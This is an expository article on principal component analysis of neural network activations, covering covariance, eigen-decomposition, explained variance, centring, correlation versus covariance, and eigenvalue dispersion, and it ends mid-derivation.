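# Principal component analysis of neural network activations: explained variance and what covariance says about how neurons interact

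## Activations, variance and covariance

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes a set of measurements along new perpendicular axes, starting with the axis along which the measurements vary most. Karl Pearson introduced it in 1901 and Harold Hotelling developed it in 1933. When researchers apply PCA to a neural network, the measurements are activations, the values of the network's internal units as it processes an input. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used PCA to follow how the internal state of a small recurrent network, a kind that takes in a sentence one word at a time, changed from word to word. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) include Elman's study in their field's early history.

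A layer of a modern network can have thousands of units, but PCA often finds that a few directions account for most of the variation in their activations. Many people interpret this as a sign that the units work together rather than individually. PCA takes a table of covariances as its input, so whether this interpretation is right depends on what those covariances measure.

### From inputs to an activation matrix

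A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. In the simplest kind, the layer multiplies the incoming list $h$ by a table of learned weights $W$, adds a learned offset $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each result separately:

$$a = \sigma(Wh + b)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The list $a$ is the layer's activation vector for that input. A neuron (or unit) is one coordinate of this vector, so "neuron 7" means the seventh number in the list for any input. Some authors use "neuron" only for layers with a nonlinear function, but the statistics below work for any coordinate of any activation vector.

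One input gives one activation vector. Running many inputs through the network and stacking the vectors gives the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. (Some authors, Barez and colleagues among them, write it the other way round, with one column per input.)

"One input" needs a careful definition when a layer produces many activation vectors per image. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, passed a million randomly chosen photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1, whose layers produce an activation vector at every point of a grid laid over the image. Keeping every vector would have made the table enormous, so they kept the vector from one random grid point per photograph. Always taking the central point would have biased the sample towards whatever tends to appear in the middle of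 photographs.

In language models, each row corresponds to a token, which is a word or piece of a word in the text. Running $M$ texts of $L$ tokens each through the model gives $M \times L$ activation vectors at each measurement point (*Transformers learn factored representations*, 2026). Vision transformers, which apply a language-model design to images, cut each image into square patches and treat the patches as tokens.

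Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors for each kind of activation they studied, mostly from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, where each vector has 4,096 coordinates. One matrix in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has 65,705 rows from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Those rows come from only 88 articles, about 750 from each. Tokens from the same article share a subject and a style, so the rows hold much less information about language in general than the same number of unrelated samples would.

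### Three places to measure in a transformer

Llama and Pythia are transformers, the design behind most current language models. For each token, a transformer carries a vector of fixed width from layer to layer. This is the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding (a learned vector that stands for that token), and every layer then adds two vectors to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell$$

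The attention output carries information from one token to another. It is the sum of contributions from several attention "heads" working in parallel, each of which takes a weighted mix of information from the tokens in view. The second vector comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which handles each token separately. The MLP expands the token's vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back to the width of the stream. Much of this vocabulary comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). They wrote that the hidden layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates. Like the formula above, their description leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Karayalçin et al. (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, use the same description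 for image models.

Researchers can build three activation matrices at the same layer, from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. All three have the same number of columns, which makes them easy to compare. The first two contain what one layer adds, while the residual stream contains everything accumulated up to that point, including the embedding. The MLP output also differs from the activations of the MLP's hidden neurons, which form a wider vector between the MLP's input and output.

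Not all models still form their hidden state as a plain sum of earlier outputs. Kimi K3, a 2026 language model with 93 layers and a stream of 7,168 coordinates, uses a learned weighted combination of them, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). An activation matrix from such a model has the same form, but its rows are no longer simple running totals.

### Mean, variance, covariance, correlation

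Write $a_{ti}$ for the activation of neuron $i$ on input $t$, with $n$ inputs in all. The mean of neuron $i$ is its average activation, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} a_{ti} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Var}(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} (a_{ti}-\bar a_i)^2$$

The variance is about one neuron. The covariance is about two, and averages the product of their distances from their means:

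$$\mathrm{Cov}(i,j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} (a_{ti}-\bar a_i)(a_{tj}-\bar a_j)$$

If both neurons tend to be above their means on the same inputs and below them on the same inputs, most of the products are positive and so is the covariance. If one tends to be high when the other is low, the covariance is negative. Dividing by the spread of both neurons gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1:

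$$\mathrm{Corr}(i,j) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(i,j)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(i)\,\mathrm{Var}(j)}}$$

Here is a made-up case with two neurons and five images. Both neurons have a mean of 3.

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − 3 | B − 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

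The squared distances for neuron A are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. They add up to 10, so the variance is 10/5 = 2. Neuron B has the same squared distances in a different order, so its variance is also 2. The products in the last column add up to 8, which gives a covariance of 8/5 = 1.6 and a correlation of 1.6/2 = 0.8.

The covariance matrix $C$ collects all of this in one table, with variances on the diagonal and covariances everywhere else:

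$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1.6 \\ 1.6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Subtracting each column's mean from the activation matrix (centring) gives a matrix $X$, and the covariance matrix for the whole layer is $C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$. *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication* (Wu and Pillow, 2025) gives the same formula in a tutorial for neuroscientists, who apply this mathematics to brain recordings. Many software packages divide by $n-1$ instead of $n$. With five images, that would turn a variance of 2 into 2.5, but the difference is negligible with ten million tokens. For the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B, $C$ covers about 8.4 million distinct pairs.

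Covariance depends on scale, which matters a great deal for PCA. If neuron B's activation were doubled on every image, its variance would rise from 2 to 8 and its covariance with A from 1.6 to 3.2, while the correlation stayed at 0.8. A neuron with large activations therefore contributes heavily to $C$ even if its correlations with other neurons are no stronger than any other neuron's.

The second is that covariance depends on the inputs as much as on the network. If we keep only images 3, 4 and 5 from the table, the correlation between A and B drops from 0.8 to 0.5, even though the weights haven't changed. The covariance of two neurons is therefore defined only for a given dataset.

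### Each neuron is an axis

The five images can also be plotted as points, with neuron A's activation on the horizontal axis and neuron B's on the vertical axis. Each image becomes a point, such as (1, 2), (2, 1) or (3, 4). The points form a cloud that stretches from the lower left to the upper right, and this slant reflects the positive covariance. A third neuron would add a third axis. A layer with 4,096 neurons gives a cloud in 4,096 dimensions, which can't be drawn, but distances and angles work the same way there.

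Studying a network one neuron at a time means looking at this cloud along one axis at a time, but we can also choose other axes. For example, we can measure from the centre of the cloud and rotate both axes by 45 degrees, so that the first points along the slant and the second points across it. Relative to the centre, image 1's coordinates change from (−2, −1) to about (−2.1, 0.7), and image 2's change from (−1, −2) to about (−2.1, −0.7). The two images differed on both neurons, but they now differ on only one coordinate. The distance between them is still about 1.4, because rotation doesn't change distances between points. PCA is a rule for choosing such a rotation from the data.

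Barez and colleagues explain that whether the original axes are special depends on the part of the network. In the hidden layer of an MLP, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change what the network computes. Researchers say that such a space has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such function acting on it, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate it, along with every weight matrix that connects to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Although the architecture doesn't favour the original axes of the residual stream, training still could, for instance through optimisers that adjust each coordinate separately.

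de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models, matched each unit in one model to its most correlated unit in the other, and checked the match on sentences they had held back. Then they rotated one model's axes at random and did the matching again. The average correlation went from 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25 with random ones. The drop is small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs. Rotations that they optimised for the purpose gave better matches than the original axes did. "Partially canonical" is their name for this in-between result, and it seems a fair one: the neurons' own axes aren't arbitrary, yet most of the agreement between two models survives when one throws those axes away.

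### Distributed representations

Distributed representations are an older reason to doubt that single neurons are the right thing to study. In a distributed representation, several neurons respond together to one property of the input, and each neuron may help represent several properties. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn such representations.

Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and the angle of the curve in the image explains the activation of a whole group of them. Finding the angle requires looking across the group. Dey and colleagues cite this well-known example and borrow a term from neuroscience for properties like the angle. They call an attribute of the input a tuning dimension if it accounts for much of the variance of a group of neurons.

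The converse happens too. Individual neurons in language models often respond strongly to several things that seem to have nothing to do with one another, which researchers call polysemanticity. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions close to perpendicular but not quite. (It remains a hypothesis; Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise without it.)

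If superposition is right, no set of perpendicular axes can give every feature an axis of its own, because there are more features than axes. This is the motivation for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An SAE has a large dictionary of learned directions, often several times as many as there are neurons, and rebuilds each activation vector $h$ as a sum of just a few of them. In the standard version, training minimises

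$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector and $z_k$ is the amount of direction $k$ in it. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises using many directions at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. PCA differs on both counts: its directions are perpendicular, with never more of them than there are neurons, and a typical activation vector has some amount of every one.

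### What covariance leaves open

Everything so far comes from observing a network as it runs. In ablation, researchers intervene by removing a neuron or a direction from the activations, letting the rest of the computation proceed, and measuring how much the output changes. "Removing" usually means replacing the activation with zero or with its mean over the dataset, and the choice can matter. Neuron A in the table never goes below 1, so setting it to zero would put the network in a state that none of the five images produces, whereas setting it to its mean of 3 removes the differences between images but keeps the usual level.

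Ablation and covariance measure different things, and covariance alone doesn't show how neurons work together. Suppose the correlation of 0.8 between neurons A and B holds up over a million more photographs. Both neurons may draw on the same signal from the previous layer, and later layers may use them as a pair. Or A may respond to whiskers and B to fur, with no part of the network combining the two, and they rise and fall together because photographs of cats contain both. The covariance could be 1.6 in either case, and PCA, which uses only the covariance matrix, could not tell the two cases apart.

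## How PCA finds directions and puts them in order

PCA computes its directions from the covariance matrix $C$. The first is the direction in which the activations have the most variance, and each later one has the most variance possible while being perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

### The variance along a direction

Start from the centred activation matrix $X$ and its covariance matrix $C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X$. A direction is a list of weights $v$, one per neuron. Multiplying each neuron's centred activation by its weight and adding up the results gives one number per input, the input's score on $v$. The scores for all inputs are $Xv$. They average zero because the columns do, so their variance is just their average square:

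$$\frac{1}{n}(Xv)^\top (Xv) = v^\top C v$$

The covariance matrix is therefore enough to compute the variance along any direction, and the neurons' own axes are special cases. For two neurons A and B, the formula expands to

$$v^\top C v = v_A^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) + v_B^2\,\mathrm{Var}(B) + 2v_Av_B\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the last term is how covariance can push the variance along a slanted direction above that of either neuron. Doubling every weight would quadruple the result without changing the direction, so PCA compares only vectors of length 1, those with $v^\top v = 1$.

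### Why the answer is an eigenvector

The standard way to maximise something under a constraint is to subtract the constraint, multiplied by an unknown number $\lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier), and look for a point where the slope is zero. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, a review for a general scientific audience, do it this way:

$$L(v) = v^\top C v - \lambda\,(v^\top v - 1), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 2Cv - 2\lambda v = 0$$

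The directions PCA finds satisfy $Cv = \lambda v$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $v$ is a vector of length 1. Multiplying a vector by $C$ usually changes its direction. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the vectors that are only scaled, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. Multiplying both sides on the left by $v^\top$ gives $v^\top C v = \lambda$, so the variance along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue. PC1, the direction with the most variance, is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

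PC2 has to maximise the same quantity while staying perpendicular to PC1, which adds a second constraint, $v^\top v_1 = 0$, with its own multiplier $\mu$. The slope condition becomes

$$2Cv - 2\lambda v - \mu v_1 = 0$$

Multiplying this by $v_1^\top$ turns the first term into $2v_1^\top C v = 2\lambda_1 v_1^\top v$, which is zero because $v$ and $v_1$ are perpendicular. The second term is zero for the same reason. That leaves $\mu = 0$, so the condition is again $Cv = \lambda v$, and PC2 is the eigenvector with the largest remaining eigenvalue. The same argument gives PC3 and all later components, because a symmetric matrix like $C$ always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors.

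The term "principal component" has more than one meaning. Jolliffe and Cadima use it only for the scores and call the weights "loadings". In machine learning, it usually means the unit-length eigenvector, which neuroscientists, as Wu and Pillow note, often call a "mode" of neural activity.

PCA orders components solely by the variance it maximises, whether that variance comes from meaningful signals, noise or a fault in the measuring equipment. Introductions often read more into the order. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026), a mathematical primer, lists "variance as informativeness" as one of two principles behind PCA. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, more carefully lists the importance of high-variance directions as an assumption, and calls it strong and sometimes incorrect. His running example is a ball bouncing on a spring, filmed by three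 cameras that each record two coordinates. The ball moves along one line, so PCA of the six coordinates recovers that line as PC1, provided the noise is small. If one camera shook by more than the ball moved, PC1 would capture the shaking instead. In a neural network, researchers have to intervene to find out whether a high-variance direction matters to the output.

### Two neurons, worked in full

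Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 3:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are the numbers $\lambda$ for which $C - \lambda I$ has determinant zero, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Here that means $(5-\lambda)^2 - 9 = 0$, so $5 - \lambda = \pm 3$ and the eigenvalues are 8 and 2. The eigenvalue 8 belongs to the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, since $C$ turns $(1,1)$ into $(8,8)$. The eigenvalue 2 belongs to $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, since $C$ turns $(1,-1)$ into $(2,-2)$.

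With only two neurons, we can also check every direction at once. A unit vector at angle $\theta$ from neuron A's axis is $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the variance along it is $5 + 3\sin 2\theta$.

| Direction | Angle | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0° | 5 | 50% |
| In between | 22.5° | 7.1 | 71% |
| PC1 | 45° | 8 | 80% |
| Neuron B | 90° | 5 | 50% |
| PC2 | 135° | 2 | 20% |

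The share in the last column, for a principal component, is its explained variance ratio:

$$\text{explained variance ratio of PC}_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_p}$$

where $p$ is the number of neurons. Scores on PC1 are proportional to the sum of the two centred activations, and scores on PC2 to their difference. If an input puts A at 3 above its mean and B at 1 above, its scores are $4/\sqrt{2} \approx 2.8$ and $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$.

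### The total stays the same

Adding up the variances gives 5 + 5 = 10 for the neurons and 8 + 2 = 10 for the components. This holds for any layer. Put the principal components side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. Because they are perpendicular and have length 1, $V^\top V = VV^\top = I$. The scores on all components are $XV$, and their covariance matrix is $V^\top C V$. Its diagonal adds up to

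$$\mathrm{tr}(V^\top C V) = \mathrm{tr}(C\,VV^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(C)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In geometric terms, the total variance is the average squared distance of the points from their centre, and rotating the axes doesn't move any points. PCA can only redistribute variance among directions.

The off-diagonal entries of the same matrix are the covariances between scores on different components. For components $i \neq j$, the covariance is $v_i^\top C v_j = \lambda_j v_i^\top v_j = 0$, so the scores are uncorrelated.

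Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. Shlens gives the example of tracking a person on a Ferris wheel. Over a full turn, the person's height and horizontal position have zero covariance, yet one number, the wheel's angle, determines both. PCA gives two components with half the variance each and cannot recover the angle, because the angle isn't a weighted sum of the coordinates.

### The best reconstruction from k directions

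Keeping only the scores on a few directions gives an approximation of the original activations. Of all choices of $k$ directions, the top $k$ principal components give the smallest squared error.

To see why, take any $k$ perpendicular unit vectors $w_1, \dots, w_k$ and project every centred activation vector onto the flat space they span. By Pythagoras, the average squared error is the total variance minus the variance that the projection keeps, $\sum_i w_i^\top C w_i$. Writing each $w_i$ in terms of the principal components turns the variance kept into

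$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i^\top C w_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \lambda_j\, c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (w_i^\top v_j)^2$$

The number $c_j$ is the squared length of the part of $v_j$ that lies in the chosen space, so it's between 0 and 1, and the $c_j$ add up to $k$. The captured variance, $\sum_j c_j \lambda_j$, is therefore largest when $c_j$ is 1 for the $k$ largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest, which means using the top $k$ components. The remaining error is the sum of the eigenvalues left out, $\lambda_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda_p$.

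A matrix has rank $k$ or less when all its rows lie in a $k$-dimensional flat space through the origin, and the closest points to the data in any such space are the data's projections onto it. So the top $k$ components give the best approximation to $X$ among all matrices of rank $k$ or less. This result is usually named after Eckart and Young, whose 1936 paper *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank* addressed a problem from the statistics of psychological tests. Erhard Schmidt had already proved a version for integral operators in 1907.

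In the two-neuron example, keeping only PC1 leaves an error of 2 out of 10. Keeping only neuron A and setting B to its mean leaves an error of 5, but this ignores the information A carries about B. The best linear estimate of B's centred activation is 3/5 of A's, which reduces the error to 3.2. Neuron A then accounts for 68% of the total variance, compared with 80% for PC1. Each neuron has 50% of the total variance, but when neurons are correlated, that figure understates how much we can reconstruct from one of them.

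Even an accurate reconstruction can leave the shape of the data open to dispute. Jolliffe and Cadima analysed nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, and the first two components explained over 95% of the variance. They read the plot as a compact group of teeth from one species and a looser group from a related animal. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, argued from the same teeth that the data form a ring with no clusters. His ring appears clearly only when he measures the distance between two teeth by the angle between them as seen from the centre. Under that measure, any cloud that lies close to a plane and surrounds its centre will look much like a ring, so the evidence against the two groups is fairly weak. His general warning is still right, because a high percentage of explained variance guarantees a small squared error, which is compatible with many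 interpretations.

### The route through the singular value decomposition

In practice, software often skips $C$ and works on $X$ directly. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a product of three:

$$X = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, as are those of $V$, and $S$ is diagonal, with non-negative entries $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$ called singular values. Substituting this into the covariance formula gives

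$$C = \frac{1}{n}X^\top X = V\,\frac{S^2}{n}\,V^\top$$

so the columns of $V$ are the principal components, the eigenvalues are $\lambda_i = s_i^2/n$, and the scores are $XV = US$. Marchetti's teeth provide a real case to check. His two largest singular values are about 24.36 and 12.2. He divides by $n-1 = 87$, which gives eigenvalues of 6.82 and 1.71, and with a total variance of about 9.1 their shares are 74.9% and 18.8%.

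The SVD saves memory when there are many neurons. For 50,000 variables, the covariance matrix alone takes 18.6 GB (Kim and You, 2023, *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*).

A centred matrix with $n$ rows has at most $n-1$ nonzero singular values, so a small dataset limits how many components PCA can find. Jolliffe and Cadima mention a genetics dataset with 59 samples of 21,225 variables, where 58 components must explain all the variance. Likewise, if we take one activation vector from a 4,096-neuron layer for each of 100 prompts, 99 components will explain all the variance, whatever the network computes.

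### What happens without centring

The SVD gives principal components only if somebody has centred the matrix first. Kim and You point out that this is easy to miss: in the statistics language R, the covariance function subtracts the means automatically, while the SVD function leaves them in. If $\bar a$ is the vector of mean activations, the uncentred version uses $C + \bar a \bar a^\top$ in place of $C$, and its first direction maximises

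$$v^\top C v + (v^\top \bar a)^2$$

The second term is largest for directions parallel to the mean vector. Suppose the two neurons from before have means of 3 and −3. The squared length of the mean vector is 18, and all of it falls along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. The total for that direction rises from 2 to 20, while the total for $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ stays at 8. The direction with the least variance now comes first, with an apparent share of the variance of 20/28, or 71%.

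Kim and You prove that, without centering, the first direction must lie close to the mean once the mean's squared length is large enough compared with the gap between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. This matters for neural networks because a ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so any ReLU neuron that is ever active has a positive mean. The effect of skipping centering varies. When Kim and You compared PCA with and without centering on four measurements of 150 iris flowers, the two plots were very similar, although most points had shifted somewhat. If PC1 is parallel to the mean, skipping centering leaves the directions unchanged and only makes the first singular value too large.

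### Covariance or correlation

Dividing each centred column by its standard deviation before running PCA gives every neuron a variance of 1. The covariance matrix of the standardised data is the correlation matrix of the original data, so the choice is between two matrices with different eigenvectors. In the example, doubling neuron B's activations changes $C$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 6 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

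PC1 is now about $(0.33, 0.94)$, mostly neuron B, and its share of the variance rises from 80% to 88%. The correlation stays at 0.6, so correlation PCA gives the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and a share of 80% both before and after the change.

Jolliffe and Cadima recommend standardising when the variables have different units, and see no need for it when they share one. The two versions can be close. On the teeth, covariance PCA gives PC1 78.8% of the variance and correlation PCA gives it 74.9%. (Marchetti presents these figures as a comparison between his calculation and one in R, but the difference is what standardising produces: Jolliffe and Cadima's own correlation version gives the same two-component total as his, 93.7%.)

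*Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks* (Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, 1994) gave an early argument for using covariance rather than correlation in PCA of neural networks. It applied PCA to contributions. A contribution is a unit's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to an output unit, so it measures what the unit sends to that output. Standardising contributions removes the size of the weight. The correlation between $w_i a_i$ and $w_j a_j$ is the same as the correlation between $a_i$ and $a_j$, apart from a possible change of sign, so a connection with a tiny weight counts as much as one with a huge weight.

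Researchers trained three small networks on each of several tasks and compared PCA of covariance matrices with their earlier analyses of correlation matrices. One task was to distinguish two interlocking spirals of 97 points each. In the covariance analysis of one network, the second and fourth components together separated all but 11 points on each spiral, while none of the correlation analyses had separated the spirals at all. In another task, the networks judged whether a sum or product was greater than, less than or equal to a given number. In the covariance analysis, the first component, with 51.1% of the variance, separated "greater" from "less", and the second, with 20.2%, separated multiplication from addition. The correlation analysis had spread these distinctions over several minor components.

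These results support using covariance to analyze contributions, at least in small networks where the researchers already knew which distinctions to look for. Shultz and colleagues rotated the components they kept to make them easier to interpret, so those components are not strictly the directions of successive maximum variance. On the spirals, the largest component, which explained 40.7% of the variance, followed one of the input coordinates rather than the distinction the network had learned.

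The argument doesn't carry over directly to plain activations. If we double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and offset and halve its outgoing weights, its activation doubles but the network computes the same function. The neuron's contributions also stay the same, but its variance in $C$ goes up fourfold. Covariance PCA therefore keeps differences of scale that may only reflect how the network divides its weights between layers, while correlation PCA removes all differences of scale, including any that matter. Neither is the correct choice in general, and an explained variance figure means little without knowing which one produced it.

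### Signs and ties

If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, with the same eigenvalue. Two programs can therefore return PC1 with opposite signs for the same data, so "high on PC1" can't be interpreted without looking at the weights. Whether two neurons' weights on a component have the same sign or opposite signs is informative, because it doesn't depend on which version the program returns.

Equal eigenvalues cause a deeper ambiguity. If two neurons both have variance 5 and covariance 0, the variance is 5 in every direction, so any perpendicular pair of directions can serve as the principal components. The Ferris wheel is an example. Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties are common and cause almost as much trouble. If a sample gives a covariance of 0.01 instead of 0, PC1 is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 5.01 and PC2 is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ with variance 4.99. If another sample gives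 −0.01, the order is reversed. The software reports specific directions in a specific order for both samples, even though both the directions and their order are due to sampling noise.

Sihag, Cavallo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Covariance Matrices*, describe how this can spoil a prediction model built on PCA scores. The model learns one coefficient for PC1 and another for PC2. Somebody then recomputes the components with more data, the two swap, and each coefficient now multiplies the wrong score. They cite a bound on the chance that an estimated component overlaps by more than a set amount with the wrong true component. The bound shrinks in proportion to

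$$\frac{1}{n\,(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)^2}$$

so halving the gap between two eigenvalues means that one needs four times as many samples for the same guarantee. The formula assumes independent samples, which tokens from the same article are not.

The space spanned by a group of components can be much more stable than the individual components. If PC3, PC4 and PC5 have eigenvalues that are nearly equal but far from those of PC2 and PC6, PCA on a new sample may mix the three thoroughly while leaving the space they span almost unchanged. It then makes sense to interpret the space, but an interpretation of PC4 alone may not hold in another sample.

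## Why strong covariance puts most variance in a few components

The two neurons with a variance of 5 each and a covariance of 3 had eigenvalues of 8 and 2. With a covariance of 0, both eigenvalues would have been 5. The total is 10 either way, so covariance only affects how unevenly the components divide it. The same is true of a layer of any size.

### The sum of squared eigenvalues

If $Cv = \lambda v$, multiplying by $C$ again gives $C^2v = \lambda^2 v$. The eigenvalues of $C^2$ are therefore the squares of the eigenvalues of $C$, and they add up to the trace of $C^2$. Because $C$ is symmetric, each diagonal entry of $C^2$ is the sum of the squares of one row of $C$. With $N$ neurons,

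$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i^2 = \mathrm{tr}(C^2) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{ij}^2$$

In the example, $8^2 + 2^2 = 68$, and $5^2 + 5^2 + 3^2 + 3^2 = 68$ as well.

Now hold the neurons' variances fixed. The sum of the eigenvalues is then fixed too, but every nonzero covariance adds to the sum of their squares, which can only happen if the eigenvalues become more unequal. Writing $\bar\lambda$ for the average eigenvalue, which is also the neurons' average variance,

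$$\sum_i (\lambda_i - \bar\lambda)^2 = \sum_i (C_{ii} - \bar\lambda)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

The eigenvalues are unequal if neurons have unequal variances or covary with each other, and equal otherwise. A negative covariance adds as much to this inequality as a positive one of the same size, because both are squared.

Evolutionary biologists use the spread of the eigenvalues to measure how strongly the parts of an animal's body vary together. *Measuring Morphological Integration Using Eigenvalue Variance* (Pavlicev, Cheverud and Wagner, 2009) recommends the correlation matrix for this, since the covariance matrix mixes the two sources of spread. In a correlation matrix every variance is 1, so the first term on the right disappears. Dividing the variance of the eigenvalues by its largest possible value, $N-1$, then gives exactly the average squared correlation (Watanabe, 2021, *Statistics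 of eigenvalue dispersion indices*).

### Components compared with the most variable neurons

Explained variance is usually reported for the first few components, and an older result applies to them more directly. The top $k$ components always hold at least as much variance as the $k$ most variable neurons. As the reconstruction argument in the previous section showed, the top $k$ components capture the most variance of any $k$ perpendicular directions, and the axes of $k$ neurons are one such set of directions.

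Issai Schur proved the inequality in 1923. Carlen and Lieb (2009), in *Short Proofs of Theorems of Mirsky and Horn*, start from a formula that makes it intuitive:

$$C_{ii} = \sum_j V_{ij}^2\, \lambda_j$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the weight of neuron $i$ on component $j$, and for each neuron the squared weights add up to 1. A neuron's variance is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Neuron A's variance of 5 is half of 8 plus half of 2. Averaging evens numbers out, so the neurons' variances can't be more unequal than the eigenvalues.

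The two sides are equal for every $k$ only when all the covariances are zero. If they are equal for every $k$, the eigenvalues are the same numbers as the neurons' variances. The squared eigenvalues and squared variances then have the same sum, so by the identity above every covariance must be zero. The two sides can be equal for a single $k$ even when some neurons covary. For example, if the two most variable neurons covary only with each other, the top two components may hold exactly as much variance as those two neurons.

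Higham (2021), in *Eigenvalue Inequalities for Hermitian Matrices*, gives an example of a random correlation matrix of five variables whose eigenvalues are about 2.27, 1.31, 0.95, 0.46 and 0.0004. The top two components account for 72% of the variance, while any two of the original variables account for 40%.

Alfred Horn proved the converse in 1954. If a list of variances and a list of eigenvalues have the same total and satisfy Schur's inequalities, some symmetric matrix has those variances on its diagonal and those eigenvalues. So if we know only that ten neurons each have a variance of 10, PC1 could explain anywhere from 10% to 100% of the total variance.

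### When every pair has the same correlation

How much covariance does it take? The simplest case is $N$ neurons, each with a variance of 1, where every pair has the same positive correlation $r$. Every row of $C$ then adds up to $1 + (N-1)r$, so the vector of ones is an eigenvector with that eigenvalue. For any direction whose weights add up to zero, the other neurons' weights sum to $-v_i$, and row $i$ of $Cv$ is

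$$v_i + r\sum_{j\neq i} v_j = v_i - r v_i = (1-r)\,v_i$$

There are $N-1$ perpendicular directions of this kind, which gives the complete list, as Pavlicev and colleagues also derive:

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (N-1)r, \qquad \lambda_2 = \dots = \lambda_N = 1 - r$$

With 100 neurons, a correlation of 0.1 gives PC1 10.9% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 gives it 50.5%.

Each neuron's activation can be modelled as a shared signal with variance $r$ plus a private part with variance $1-r$, although other mechanisms could produce the same matrix and therefore the same eigenvalues. The score on PC1 is the sum of all the centred activations divided by $\sqrt{N}$. The $N$ copies of the shared signal reinforce each other and contribute $N^2r$ to the variance of the sum, while the private parts partly cancel and contribute only $N(1-r)$. Adding these contributions and dividing by $N$ gives the variance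 of the score, $\lambda_1 = Nr + 1 - r$. PC1's share of the total variance is $r + (1-r)/N$, which is close to the correlation $r$ in a large layer.

Real measurements can come close to this model. Pavlicev and colleagues analysed the lengths of seven wing feathers from 64 museum goshawks, and the average correlation between the lengths was about 0.95. The formula predicts a first eigenvalue of 6.7 out of 7, or 96% of the variance. In their plot, the first component has nearly all the variation and the other eigenvalues are almost equal.

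### The participation ratio

PC1's share says nothing about how the rest of the variance is divided. The participation ratio summarises the whole eigenspectrum in one number:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, lies between 1 and $N$. If $M$ eigenvalues equal $\lambda$ and the rest are zero, it is $(M\lambda)^2 / (M\lambda^2) = M$. For the two neurons whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues 8 and 2, it is 100/68, or about 1.5.

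The sum-of-squares identity makes it possible to calculate the participation ratio without finding any eigenvalues. In the equal-correlation case, the eigenvalues add up to $N$. The squared entries of $C$ are $N$ ones on the diagonal and $N(N-1)$ copies of $r^2$ elsewhere, so

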